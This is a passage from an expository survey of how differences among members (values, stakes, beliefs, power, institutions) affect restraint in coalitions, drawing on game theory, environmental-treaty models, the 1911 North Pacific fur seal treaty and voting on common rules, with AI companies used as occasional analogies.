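# How differences in values and institutions affect cooperation and restraint in coalitions

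## What counts as difference, and what counts as restraint

A coalition is a group of parties that have agreed, formally or not, to act together while each stays independent. Many coalitions exist to keep their members from doing something, such as overfishing, raising tariffs, building more warships, or training more capable AI models faster than safety work can follow. A member shows restraint when it forgoes something that would benefit it and harm the others. The temptation persists because each member does best if the others hold back and it does not.

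Members of real coalitions usually differ from one another, which political scientists call heterogeneity. They have given three answers to whether a heterogeneous coalition can keep its members restrained. The first is that a coalition needs similar members, because parties that want the same things agree on terms more easily and trust each other to keep them. The second is that differences help, because parties that care about different things can trade, and a large member may take on burdens that equal members would leave to one another. The third is that the design of the agreement matters more than how similar the members are, because rules on membership, inspection and punishment determine what effect their differences have.

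### Five kinds of difference

Testing any of these answers requires specifying which kind of difference it refers to. Five kinds matter here. The examples from AI companies describe types of company, not particular companies.

| Kind | Between states | Between AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Values | One government wants to end whaling altogether; another wants to hunt whales sustainably. | One company thinks anyone should be free to download and alter a model; another thinks its developer should keep control. |
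| Stakes | An island state loses land to a rising sea; an oil exporter loses revenue from emission cuts. | A start-up lives on selling access to its models; a conglomerate can fall back on advertising. |
| Beliefs about the danger | Two governments that both want fish in twenty years disagree about how near the stock is to collapse. | The leaders of one company take loss of control over an advanced system seriously; those of another think it remote. |
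| Power | A nuclear-armed state can threaten retaliation that most treaty members cannot. | One company owns the data centres for the largest training runs; another rents them from a competitor. |
| Institutions | A US president needs two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty; the leader of a one-party state needs no vote that an opponent could win. | A founder with most of the votes can drop a pledge alone; elsewhere a board must agree. |

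These kinds of difference are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour. Three governments may reject the same fishing quota for different reasons. One cares little whether any fish are left in fifty years, another has ports with no other work, and the third has scientists who estimate that there are more fish. A better survey might persuade the government that doubts the figures, and compensation might persuade the one with the ports, but neither would do much to persuade the one that cares little about future stocks.

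Schlager and Blomquist argue in *Resolving Common Pool Resource Dilemmas and Heterogeneities Among Resource Users* that, among people who share water or fish, whether a difference can be remedied depends on its source. They trace differences to the physical setting, the community and the rules in force. If some farmers lack data about a river because a rule bars them from it, a new rule solves the problem, but it won't help much if their neighbours distrust them and withhold the data. Often an advantage has several sources, and no single reform removes it. A user may have money for consultants, a good position on the river, a legal claim to official figures and years of practice in sharing information with friends.

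### How researchers measure the differences

The standard source for states' values is the voting record of the UN General Assembly, which researchers use to estimate ideal points. An ideal point is the policy a party would choose if it could decide alone, placed on a scale. In a typical model, state *i* has a position θᵢ, and its leaning on resolution *v* is βᵥθᵢ plus random noise, where βᵥ measures how sharply the resolution divides the two ends of the scale. A high total means one vote, a low total means the opposite vote, and a middling total means an abstention. Researchers then find the positions that make the actual votes most probable.

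Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, used General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2012 to place states on a single dimension, which they interpret as a state's position toward the US-led liberal order. Most earlier work had compared pairs of states by how similarly they voted. That similarity can change when the Assembly takes up different topics, even if no government has changed its mind, so Bailey and colleagues used the content of the agenda to make the years comparable.

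The method still misses a good deal. Most Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a vote commits a state to little. A single scale can also place two states close together when they disagree on the matter in hand, and a state's position toward the liberal order is weak evidence of whether it would let foreign inspectors into a data centre. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, noted that dynamic models of the votes had used only one dimension, and tried two. Other studies use different data. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) uses the sponsorship of resolutions, while Bailey, Lee and Voeten, in *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches*, used speeches because the Council has few contested votes. All of these sources record governments' public positions,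 which reflect stakes and beliefs as well as values.

Statistical studies usually measure institutions by regime type, meaning a state's place on a scale from autocracy to democracy. The Polity project grades states from −10 to +10 on matters such as how a country chooses its executive and what limits the executive faces. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, combines the judgements of country experts into indices that run from 0 to 1. Two states with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to a treaty partner, such as whether a court can order the government to keep its commitments or whether a ministry has the right to enter a company's premises.

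Researchers can measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a country's shares of world population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel output, soldiers and military spending. The index suits a twentieth-century war better than a contest over computing. Economists estimate stakes by what each party would gain or lose, and researchers rely on surveys and public statements to measure beliefs. The parties have a motive to distort this evidence. For example, a government that hopes for compensation will overstate its losses. AI companies have no voting records or regime scores, so researchers have to work from charters, share structures and published policies, many of which the companies wrote with an audience in mind.

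### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theory helps explain why restraint is hard and when it can last. Suppose two parties meet repeatedly, and each time each one either holds back or breaches. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both breach, each gets 1. If only one breaches, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single meeting, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaching, whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both breach, and each gets 1.

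Repetition helps because a breach today can cost something tomorrow. How much that cost weighs depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period against the present one. Suppose each party holds back until the other breaches, and from then on breaches for ever. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. The two courses open to a party are then worth:

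- restraint: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- breach: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint holds if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A party that breaches gains 2 once, then loses 2 in every later period because it gets 1 instead of 3. At a discount factor of one half, the later losses together are worth exactly 2 today, the same as the gain. At a lower discount factor, the gain is larger than the losses. For other payoffs, the threshold discount factor is the extra payoff from a lone breach over mutual restraint, divided by the difference between the payoffs from a lone breach and a mutual breach.

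The result shows when restraint is possible, but it doesn't predict that restraint will happen, because two parties that expect each other to breach can keep breaching forever at any discount factor. It also assumes that each side notices a breach immediately. If noticing takes two periods, the party that breaches collects 5 twice, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, and the threshold rises to about 0.71.

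Differences in stakes, beliefs and values all change the payoffs in this game. A party that could win 9 from a lone breach needs a discount factor of at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75 to hold back. A party that considers the danger exaggerated, and expects 2.5 from mutual breach where the other expects 1, needs at least 0.8. Values can be a greater obstacle to restraint. Schlager and Blomquist borrow the idea of a competitive orientation from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. A party with this orientation counts only the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. Mutual restraint and mutual breach are then both worth 0 to it and a lone breach is worth 5, so no discount factor below 1 will hold it back. Power affects who can punish whom. Institutions affect how quickly others notice a breach and how far ahead a leader looks. Unequal discount factors among members create a separate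 difficulty.

The game has a single cooperative outcome, but real negotiators usually face several possible agreements, each with different winners. Fishing crews may agree that the total catch must fall, then quarrel over whether to cut equally or in proportion to what each has invested in boats. Differences that did not prevent a deal can still undo it afterwards. In Schlager and Blomquist's example, a fisher whose quota is too small to live on will see a choice between breaking the rules and going out of business. They add that better-equipped users may be able to sell their catch outside the market that the monitors watch.

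### Depth, breadth and durability

Comparing agreements requires knowing their depth, breadth and durability. Depth is how far an agreement makes its members depart from what they would otherwise have done. Breadth is how many of the relevant parties it includes. Greater depth may mean less breadth. Durability is how long members actually keep to the agreement, which can be much shorter than the time it is formally in force.

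The definition of depth comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, who had found that states nearly always comply with their treaties and that punishment does little to explain this. On this "managerial" view, breaches mostly result from vague texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and the remedy is consultation, assistance and openness.

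Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but rejected the lesson drawn from it. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaty required little. They compare this to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals but play no more wrong notes than before. The rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

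In one model, two states would each charge a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty, and each has a discount factor of 0.95. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment must also grow.

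The historical cases mostly fit. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the United States and the Soviet Union already had or were building, and its successor allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where rules did become much stricter, as in world trade, enforcement grew too. The World Trade Organization approves retaliation unless all its members object. States breached the Washington Naval Treaty, an ambitious limit on warships between the world wars, many times. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American ones were closer to 36,000.

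Oil tankers are the most interesting case because the managerial scholars had cited them as evidence for their own view. Under the limits in force from 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount of oil. A new convention then required separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner installed them. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could now detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. But a tank is also far easier to inspect than a discharge at sea, so we can't tell from this case how much of the improvement came from punishment and how much from inspection.

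The agreements at the end of the Cold War on medium-range missiles, conventional forces and strategic arms are awkward cases, because they required deep cuts without any provision for enforcement. The last of them reduced strategic warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues grant this, but reply that the treaties look deeper than they were because the cuts are measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that had ceased to exist. The reply seems fair, but it also shows the main weakness of measuring a treaty's depth this way, since nobody observes what states would have done without the treaty. The proposed substitutes are the situation at signing and the trend of the years before, and Downs and colleagues call both crude. Even so, their warning still holds that a very mixed coalition with a perfect record of compliance may have settled on what its least willing member was going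 to do anyway.

### Where the question came from

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument for difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a common benefit is worth 100 to a group and costs 30 to provide. If ten equal members each receive 10, none will pay for it alone. If one member receives 40, it will pay the full 30 because it still gains, and the rest will benefit without paying. Olson called such a group privileged. His logic applies only partly to restraint, because a large member cannot hold back on behalf of the others. But it can pay for inspectors or take on the burden of punishing a breach.

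Olson's puzzle led to two bodies of research that for a long time had little contact. Students of international relations asked how states cooperate with no world government above them. Anthropologists, economists and political scientists asked how villagers manage common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation canals, where whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. *Local Commons and Global Interdependence* (Keohane and Ostrom 1994) brought the two together. Robert Keohane had studied international regimes and Elinor Ostrom village commons. They compared the two because villagers may be no more able than states to call on a distant authority to enforce a bargain. Contributors used theory, laboratory experiments and field studies to examine two variables in particular, the number of parties and their heterogeneity.

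*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, argued that local and global commons share an underlying logic despite their difference in scale. It treated the diversity of organisations in world politics as a complication that could also make a global regime more robust.

The two literatures disagreed about the effects of heterogeneity and of the number of parties. *The Politics of Scope* (Snidal 1994) explained that researchers had been treating the number and variety of parties as given, when they often result from the rules. Successful commons control their membership, either by keeping people out or by making those inside contribute. Some rely on the backing of an outside institution, some leave enforcement to the users, and some set up a local centre of authority, so the options go beyond the anarchy and hierarchy familiar from international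 relations. Ostrom came to hold that neither size nor heterogeneity has a uniform effect, and that researchers should ask how a given difference changes the costs and benefits of reaching and keeping an agreement. The later paper *Local and Global Governance and the Challenge of Heterogeneity* goes further and makes heterogeneity, with the variety of institutions that follows from it, the core of the research programme.

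Snidal's point favours the view that design comes first, and it weakens much of the evidence that likeness helps cooperation. If the members of a fishing village are all alike and all obey the rules, their likeness may be the reason, but the village may also have years earlier excluded everyone it expected to cheat.

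## Unequal stakes, and who joins, leaves or pays

A treaty has to offer states a reason to join, because no state is obliged to sign, whereas a village can turn away people it distrusts. Each government compares what it would get by joining with what it would get by staying out. Staying out is often attractive, since an outsider benefits from the members' restraint without having to restrain itself. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution treaties, and their models show quite precisely how unequal stakes affect who joins.

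### The membership game

The standard model comes from the study of price cartels and has two stages. In the first, all parties simultaneously decide whether to join a single coalition that is open to everyone. In the second, they choose how much restraint to show. Members choose the amounts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes only its own. Because the parties anticipate the second stage when they decide whether to join, economists solve the game backwards. They work out what each party would get under every possible coalition, then check whether any member would want to leave or any outsider would want to join.

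Write πᵢ(S) for what party *i* gets when the coalition is S. The coalition is stable if it passes two tests:

- internal stability: πᵢ(S) ≥ πᵢ(S without *i*) for every member *i*, so no member gains by leaving
- external stability: πⱼ(S) ≥ πⱼ(S with *j*) for every outsider *j*, so no outsider gains by joining

Payments between members make the internal test easier to pass. Transfers can hold a coalition together if and only if its members' total payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by leaving. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) uses a rule that gives each member its leaving payoff plus a share of whatever remains.

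The model assumes that members do what they agreed. Members may therefore be tempted to break the agreement after joining, as in the repeated game, in addition to the temptation to stay out.

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett used models of this kind to identify what he called the paradox of cooperation. When full cooperation would bring large gains, few parties join and the treaty achieves little, so nearly everyone joins only when there is little to gain. For thirty years most of the support for the details came from simulations, until *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) gave a full analytical proof. Downs and colleagues give a similar warning that full compliance may mean a treaty required very little, but the paradox concerns full membership rather than compliance.

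### Four parties, with equal and unequal stakes

In an example with invented numbers, four parties each choose an amount of restraint, *q*, and Q is the total. Each party gains *b* for every unit of Q, whoever provides it, and loses *q*²/2 from its own restraint. The loss from one more unit of restraint is about *q*, so an outsider increases its restraint until *q* equals its own *b*. Members count each other's benefits, so each member increases its restraint until *q* equals the sum of all members' *b*'s.

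Suppose *b* is 2 for everyone. With no agreement, each party chooses 2, Q is 8, and each gets 2 × 8 − 2²/2 = 14. In the full coalition, each chooses 8, Q is 32, and each gets 2 × 32 − 8²/2 = 32. But if one party leaves, the remaining three choose 6 each and the leaver chooses 2. Q falls to 20 and the leaver gets 2 × 20 − 2²/2 = 38, so every party would rather be the one that leaves. Payments don't help, because the coalition has 128 to share and would need 4 × 38 = 152 to keep everybody in.

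A party that expected the whole agreement to collapse if it left would stay, because it would get only 14 by leaving. But the threat of collapse is hard to believe, because the three remaining parties would get 22 each by carrying on and only 14 each by giving up.

A coalition of three is just stable, because a member would get 22 whether it stayed or left. In this model, three is the largest stable coalition for any number of equal parties. Among four parties, a coalition of three is still worthwhile because it raises total restraint from 8 to 20. Among a hundred parties that each have a *b* of 1, it raises the total only from 100 to 106, while full cooperation would raise it to 10,000.

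If one party instead has a *b* of 5 and the other three each have a *b* of 1, the *b*'s still add up to 8, so the full coalition chooses the same restraint as before and again earns 128. But what each party could get elsewhere is very different.

| Payoff per party | Equal stakes (*b* = 2) | High stake (*b* = 5) | Low stake (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 14 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Full coalition without transfers | 32 | 128 | 0 |
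| Leaving the full coalition | 38 | 57.5 | 21.5 |
| Full coalition with transfers | fails | 59 | 23 |

The four leaving payoffs now sum to 57.5 + 3 × 21.5 = 122, which is 6 less than the coalition earns. If the four share that 6 equally, the high-stake party pays each of the others 23 and keeps 59. It gives away more than half of its 128 but still ends up with 1.5 more than it would get by leaving. Olson's large member could not hold back on behalf of the others, but in this example it can pay them to hold back.

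Without transfers, the low-stake parties get nothing from the full coalition, which is less than they had with no agreement, so they leave. A smaller coalition does not last either while membership is open. If two or three low-stake parties form one, the high-stake party wants to join, and once it does, the low-stake parties' share of the work grows to exceed their benefit.

### When inequality helps

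Finus and McGinty work out the general case, in which the parties may also differ in how costly restraint is. With transfers, the distribution of benefits matters most. When costs are equal, a coalition of *m* members can hold if the squares of the members' shares of its total benefit add up to at least (*m* − 2)/(2*m* − 3). For four members, that threshold is 0.4. A coalition with equal stakes falls short at 0.25, while one with stakes of 5, 1, 1 and 1 can hold, at about 0.44. If the highest stake were 4 instead of 5, the sum would be too low. The threshold rises towards one half as the coalition grows, so a large coalition needs very unequal stakes, such as one member with about 71 percent of the total benefit.

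Unequal benefits help here more than unequal costs because of what the parties do before they agree. Each party holds back until one more unit of restraint costs it as much as it gains. The party with a *b* of 5 has therefore continued until a unit costs it 5, while its neighbours have stopped at 1. Shifting some of the work to the neighbours saves money, and only members share the saving. If everyone has the same stake, everyone has stopped at the same cost per unit, even if their costs rise at different rates, so membership offers no such saving.

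Without transfers the requirements are much harsher. If one party's costs are *c* times *q*²/2, then every member *i* must satisfy

2*c*ᵢ × (sum of 1/*c*ⱼ over the other members) ≥ (the others' total benefit ÷ *i*'s own benefit)².

For a low-stake party in the example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 49. Such a party can be kept in the coalition if restraint is costly for it, because the coalition then requires little restraint from it. Costs therefore have to be high where benefits are low, which is the negative relation that Finus and McGinty insist on. If the relation is positive, the parties with the lowest costs provide most of the restraint but benefit least from it, and no coalition of three or more members survives.

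The range of cost differences that keeps everyone in the coalition is narrow, however. With one high-stake party and three low-stake ones, as before, the condition above means no difference in costs will keep all four in unless the high stake is at least 12 times the low one. At 15 times, restraint has to cost the low-stake parties between 142.5 and 150 times as much as it costs the high-stake party. Below that range the low-stake parties leave, and above it the high-stake party leaves.

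In Finus and McGinty's example, two of the ten parties have 84 percent of the benefit and costs less than a thousandth of the others'. The full coalition holds without any payment and more than doubles total restraint, which makes it an exception to Barrett's paradox. Yet those two parties supply over 99 percent of the restraint, and by the same formulas an agreement between them alone would achieve about nine tenths of the gain in payoffs. Finus and McGinty concede that the case needs very skewed stakes and costs. The working paper was subtitled "Diversity Pays!", which became "Diversity may pay!" in the journal version, *The anti-paradox of cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2019).

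They expect the unfavourable pattern for climate change. They think industrial countries value emission cuts highly but face steep costs, while most developing countries could cut cheaply but consider the problem less pressing. A coalition without payments would therefore be tiny, but one in which industrial countries paid developing countries could be large. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries shows that governments sometimes agree to such payments.

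Other economists agree that transfers bring in more members but doubt that the new members add much. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, modelled two types of country that differ in how much pollution harms them. Transfers enlarged the coalition, especially when the types differed more, but all the additional members came from the type that suffers less. Total emissions hardly fell and welfare hardly rose, which they read as confirming Barrett's paradox. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, had found nearly the opposite in simulations of 20 unequal nations, where stable coalitions could achieve 72 percent of the possible gain in payoffs, compared with 9 percent among equal nations.

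Part of this disagreement probably comes from what the models assume about outsiders. In Finus and McGinty's model, an outsider shows the same restraint whatever the coalition does. In a model like that of Diamantoudi and colleagues, where damage grows faster as pollution builds up, an outsider has less reason to cut emissions when others do, and its extra emissions cancel some of their effort. Another part comes from the differences between parties that each model allows. McGinty's nations gain from trading pollution permits because some can cut emissions more cheaply than others. Paying a party with little at stake to join achieves little unless that party can make large cuts cheaply.

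In *Global Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, Eichner and Pethig (2014) modelled countries that trade fuel and goods but make no transfers to each other. Identical countries could sustain a full coalition if climate damage was low, but the coalition broke up once the damage became unequal enough. When fuel was scarce enough, a small difference in countries' demand for it discouraged the full coalition, while a larger difference restored it.

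*Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) studies cases in which the smallest contribution determines the result for everybody, as when one lax country lets money launderers into the whole financial system. Only unequal parties need an agreement, because identical parties will match each other's contributions anyway. Without transfers, the agreement fails because the least interested party sets the level for all. If the others can pay that party to contribute more, even a coalition of all parties may hold.

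### Parties that want opposite things

In the cases so far, all parties wanted more restraint and disagreed only about who should provide it. In other disputes, some parties want more of an action and others want less. For example, a government may want to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, while its neighbour fears the effect on its own rainfall. Ansink and Weikard (2023), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, compare such cases to a room in which some people turn up the heating while others open the windows.

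In their model, each party has an ideal point for a shared level, such as the temperature, and can raise or lower that level at a cost. Suppose two parties have ideal points of −1 and +1, and the level is 0 if neither acts. Without an agreement, each pushes the level one unit toward its ideal point, so the level stays at 0 and both bear a cost for no change. If they agree to do nothing, the level is still 0 but their losses are halved. This agreement requires only restraint, and it is valuable because the parties disagree about the ideal level.

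Suppose four parties have ideal points of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the level again starts at 0. Without an agreement, they push by −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the level ends at 2. In the full coalition, each pushes up by 0.59 and the level ends at 2.35. Their combined payoff rises from −2 to 0.76. The full coalition is the only stable one. Only the party that wants 2 would gain by leaving, and a small payment is enough to keep it in.

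The party that wants 1 has now agreed to help push the level further above its ideal point. It gets −0.09, slightly less than the 0 it got with no agreement. It stays because it would get −1.39 if it stood alone against the other three. A good part of the stability that Ansink and Weikard find comes from this fear of being left out, so a stable coalition may include members that would have been better off if it had never formed.

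Their general result is that, with transfers, the full coalition holds unless the parties are almost alike. Likeness depends on how far the parties' ideal points are from the starting level as well as from each other. Three parties whose ideal points lie one unit apart hold together as long as the lowest ideal point is no more than about 4 units from the starting level. Beyond that, they all want a big move in the same direction, so they disagree less about direction and are again tempted to let others do the work.

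The result is encouraging for coalitions with differing values, but it may not apply to a government that thinks all whaling is wrong. Every party in the model will accept a worse level if paid enough, whereas such a government may refuse any payment.

### Paying in kind

Transfers can take the form of concessions instead of money. Suppose that country A would gain 10 if country B stopped overfishing, and B would lose 4 by stopping. Suppose also that B would gain 10 if A stopped polluting a shared river, and A would lose 4 by stopping. Neither will make its concession without getting something in return, but if they trade concessions, each gains a net 6. This is called issue linkage, and it depends on differences between the parties, because each must care more about the other's concession than about its own.

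In *Heterogeneity, Linkage and Commons Problems*, Martin (1994) argues that differences in power and in how strongly states care about an issue can make cooperation more likely, provided states can credibly link issues. Voting rules affect how much linkage they need. A simple majority can ignore a reluctant member, but under unanimity the others have to win it over with a concession on another issue.

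A linked deal is hard to make credible because one side can break its promise after the other has kept its own. Once B has scrapped its fishing boats, for example, A may go back to polluting the river. Martin finds that strict domestic ratification rules make such deals more credible, presumably because a government can't as easily keep only the half it likes once its legislature has approved the whole package. A country that is slow to ratify may therefore be a better partner in a linked deal than one whose leader can make promises immediately.

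Linkage can also strengthen the punishment for a breach. In the repeated game described earlier, a party needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 to hold back when a lone breach would win it 5, and at least 0.75 when it would win 9. If the same party faces both temptations on separate issues, and the other side will respond to a breach on either by ending cooperation on both, then a party that breaches will do so on both at once and win 14. Mutual restraint on the two issues is worth 6 per period and mutual breach 2, so the threshold becomes (14 − 6)/(14 − 2), or about 0.67. A party with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore break the harder agreement if it stood alone, but will keep both when they are linked.

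Linking can also destroy an agreement that would have survived alone, as happens to the easier agreement in the same example when the discount factor is 0.6. It also lets an outside quarrel over one issue end cooperation on the other. If each of two issues has an independent 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, and the collapse of one ends the other, the combined bargain has a 19 percent chance of ending that year.

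Extortion is the other weakness, and it affects cash payments as much as linkage. A party that expects others to pay for its restraint may go beyond overstating its losses and start a harmful activity in order to be paid to stop. From outside, a state seeking compensation for a real loss is hard to distinguish from one making a threat. A coalition can protect itself by paying parties to stop only those activities that were under way before the talks began, though this rewards whoever did the most damage early.

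### The fur seals of the North Pacific

The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 put much of this into practice. The United States, Russia and Japan owned the islands where the seals bred. Japanese and Canadian hunters killed seals in the open sea, and Britain conducted Canada's foreign policy. On land, hunters could pick out young males and spare the breeding females, but at sea they could hardly choose. Ending the hunt at sea would leave more seals, but the owners of the islands would benefit while the sea hunters lost their trade.

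An earlier attempt had failed because Britain refused to join. The United States, Japan and Russia had signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* in 1897 on the condition that Britain joined.

The 1911 treaty, formally the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, banned sealing at sea north of the thirtieth parallel and gave sealskins to the countries that lost by the ban. The United States and Russia each gave 15 percent of their yearly catch on land to Canada and 15 percent to Japan. Japan, which had a small herd, gave 10 percent each to the United States, Canada and Russia. If a British island ever acquired a herd, Britain would owe the other three 10 percent each. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, which it was to recover later from their skins.

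Payment in skins gave the former sea hunters a reason to want the herds to grow. A Canadian crew that went back to killing seals at sea would have reduced Canada's own income. But an owner could stop killing seals on its islands and leave the others with no skins to share, and the negotiators planned for this. The United States could suspend its kill, but it then normally owed Britain and Japan $10,000 a year each. Russia and Japan could suspend theirs only in the first five years, and in the following ten they generally had to kill at least 5 percent of their herds. Payments could stop when a herd became dangerously small, which for the American herd meant fewer than 100,000 animals.

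The convention's other provisions made leaving or cheating less attractive. Members closed their ports to sealing ships and their markets to skins without an official certificate. The treaty valued skins at London prices, which suggests that losing the British market alone would cost an outsider a lot. Any member's patrol could seize an offending ship on the high seas, but only the ship's own country could try the crew, which spared governments from having their citizens tried in foreign courts.

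The treaty had a fixed term of fifteen years, after which any party could end it with twelve months' notice. None did so until October 1940, so four governments with very unequal stakes kept up the agreement for almost fifteen years while each was free to leave. The membership game predicts this for unequal parties with transfers, whereas equal parties in the example above could not have kept up such an agreement. But the treaty combined payments with closed markets, so the case cannot show how long payments alone would have worked.

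Japan was the member that left the treaty. In a 1940 note, its foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, ended the treaty under its exit clause and offered to negotiate a new one (U.S. State Department, 1940). In 1941 the American embassy reminded the State Department that Japan had for many years given the same reasons for wanting a revision. The embassy also doubted that sealing at sea would bring Japan large profits without access to the American fur market.

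Reasons that had not changed for years can't by themselves explain why Japan acted in 1940. Disputes with the United States over other matters may have been partly responsible. The U.S. State Department had given notice in July 1939 that it would end the commerce treaty between the two countries, and relations were worsening in many other areas. However, Matsuoka mentioned none of this in his note, and the timing is the only evidence for the connection.

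The seals remained a common interest after the quarrel ended. In 1957 the United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* (1957). Although it was called interim, it remained in force until October 1984.

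## One rule for all, or different duties for different members

The fur seal treaty gave its members different duties: some had to share their sealskins, and others had to give up hunting seals at sea. Many agreements set a single rule for everybody, such as a common tariff or the same limit on emissions. A single rule is easier to negotiate and to check. But if the members differ widely, a rule strict enough to satisfy the most willing may keep the least willing out, and a rule that everyone will accept may change very little.

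### Voting on a single rule

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) model an organisation whose members vote on a single policy that binds them all. Each state has a preferred level of cooperation, and the votes of reluctant members make the policy weaker. The model therefore implies that it is better to start with the states that want the most cooperation and admit others only as they become more willing.

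Suppose, for illustration, that eleven states emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units of a pollutant, 66 in total, and each wants the common cap set at its own present level. If all eleven vote by simple majority, the cap is 6, because states 1 to 6 would vote down anything looser and states 6 to 11 anything stricter. If the five lowest emitters form a separate group and vote the same way, they get a stricter cap of 3, but it covers only those five states.

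| Agreement | Members | Total emissions | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Cap of 3 for the five lowest emitters | 5 | 63 | 3 |
| Cap of 6 for everyone | 11 | 51 | 15 |

The small group has the stricter rule, but it cuts only 3 units because its members never emitted much. The broad agreement looks shallower but cuts five times as much. It is also deeper if we measure depth by how far members depart from what they would have done anyway, with an average cut of about 1.4 units per member against 0.6. This comparison assumes that the high emitters sign. State 11 would have to give up nearly half its emissions under a rule it voted against, and it can refuse to sign.

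### The case for starting small

The case for the small group depends on what happens as it grows. Suppose the five founders set their cap of 3 and then admit the other states one at a time, lowest emitter first. Changing the cap takes two thirds of the votes, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed. When state 6 joins, three of the six members want a looser cap, but they need four. Those who want a looser cap also fall short when states 7 and 8 join. When state 9 joins, they have the six votes out of nine that they need. They can loosen the cap to 4 but no further, because state 4 is then content and they need its vote. Even after all eleven states have joined, they cannot raise it to 5. Total emissions fall to 38, compared with 51 if all eleven had voted at the start.

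Latecomers have to accept a cap they would never have voted for, which they may do if membership brings something they can't get outside. A country that wants to join the European Union has to deal with about 170,000 pages of existing law, according to Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, but it gains access to a very large market. A country outside a pollution treaty, however, breathes the cleaner air anyway. Starting small therefore suits coalitions that can keep their benefits from outsiders and looks much less promising for others.

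The European Union began with six states, and its rules became more demanding as it grew. This fits the advice to start small, but also shows that new members need not weaken an organisation's rules. The political scientist Robert Pahre has suggested that when members jointly provide a benefit, each new member is also a new contributor. An agreement among a few similar neighbours may also become demanding because they are similar, whatever the order in which others join.

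Admitting states in order of willingness also requires members to judge how willing an applicant is. In a computer simulation by Gray and colleagues, members vote for applicants they expect to move policy their way, and misjudge an applicant more often the further it is from their own position. Organisations whose founders differ widely grow faster in the simulation and drift further from their original purpose, because each mistaken admission adds a vote for more applicants of the same kind.

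One real case is Mercosur, a trade bloc that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991 to open their markets. After their own economic crises, its members found Venezuela's oil attractive and admitted the country under Hugo Chávez. A former Brazilian foreign minister called this a tremendous error by people who had thought they could influence Chávez. The simulation can't measure how often such errors happen, but it does show how one could undo years of careful selection.

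### Letting duties differ

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that reluctant members dilute an agreement only if everyone must adopt the same policy. Suppose two states are ready to cut their pollution of a shared sea sharply and a third is not. The first two would not win over the third by polluting more themselves, because it wants to keep its own emissions high but has no wish for theirs to be high. They can accept strict limits for themselves and give the third a looser limit that is still below its present emissions, which leaves all three better off.

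A common limit also has the side effect that states below it can rise to it without breaking the agreement. If all eleven states in the example emitted the 6 units they were allowed, the total would be 66, the same as with no agreement. The small group would do no better, since five states emitting 3 units each would emit as much in total as they did before. Similarly, some members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken to match the common external tariff. The United States retaliated, in what became known as the Chicken War.

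Suppose the duties differ instead, so that the five lowest emitters keep their cap of 3 and each of the other six cuts 2 units. The total is again 51, but state 11 cuts 2 units instead of 5, so it has less reason to refuse. Some of the work moves to the states in the middle, such as state 6, which had nothing to cut under the common cap and now has to cut 2 units.

Gilligan makes the argument precise with a model in which each state *i* chooses a level of pollution xᵢ. It would like to emit zᵢ itself and would like the others to emit nothing, so its payoff is

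−(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − (sum of xⱼ² over all other states).

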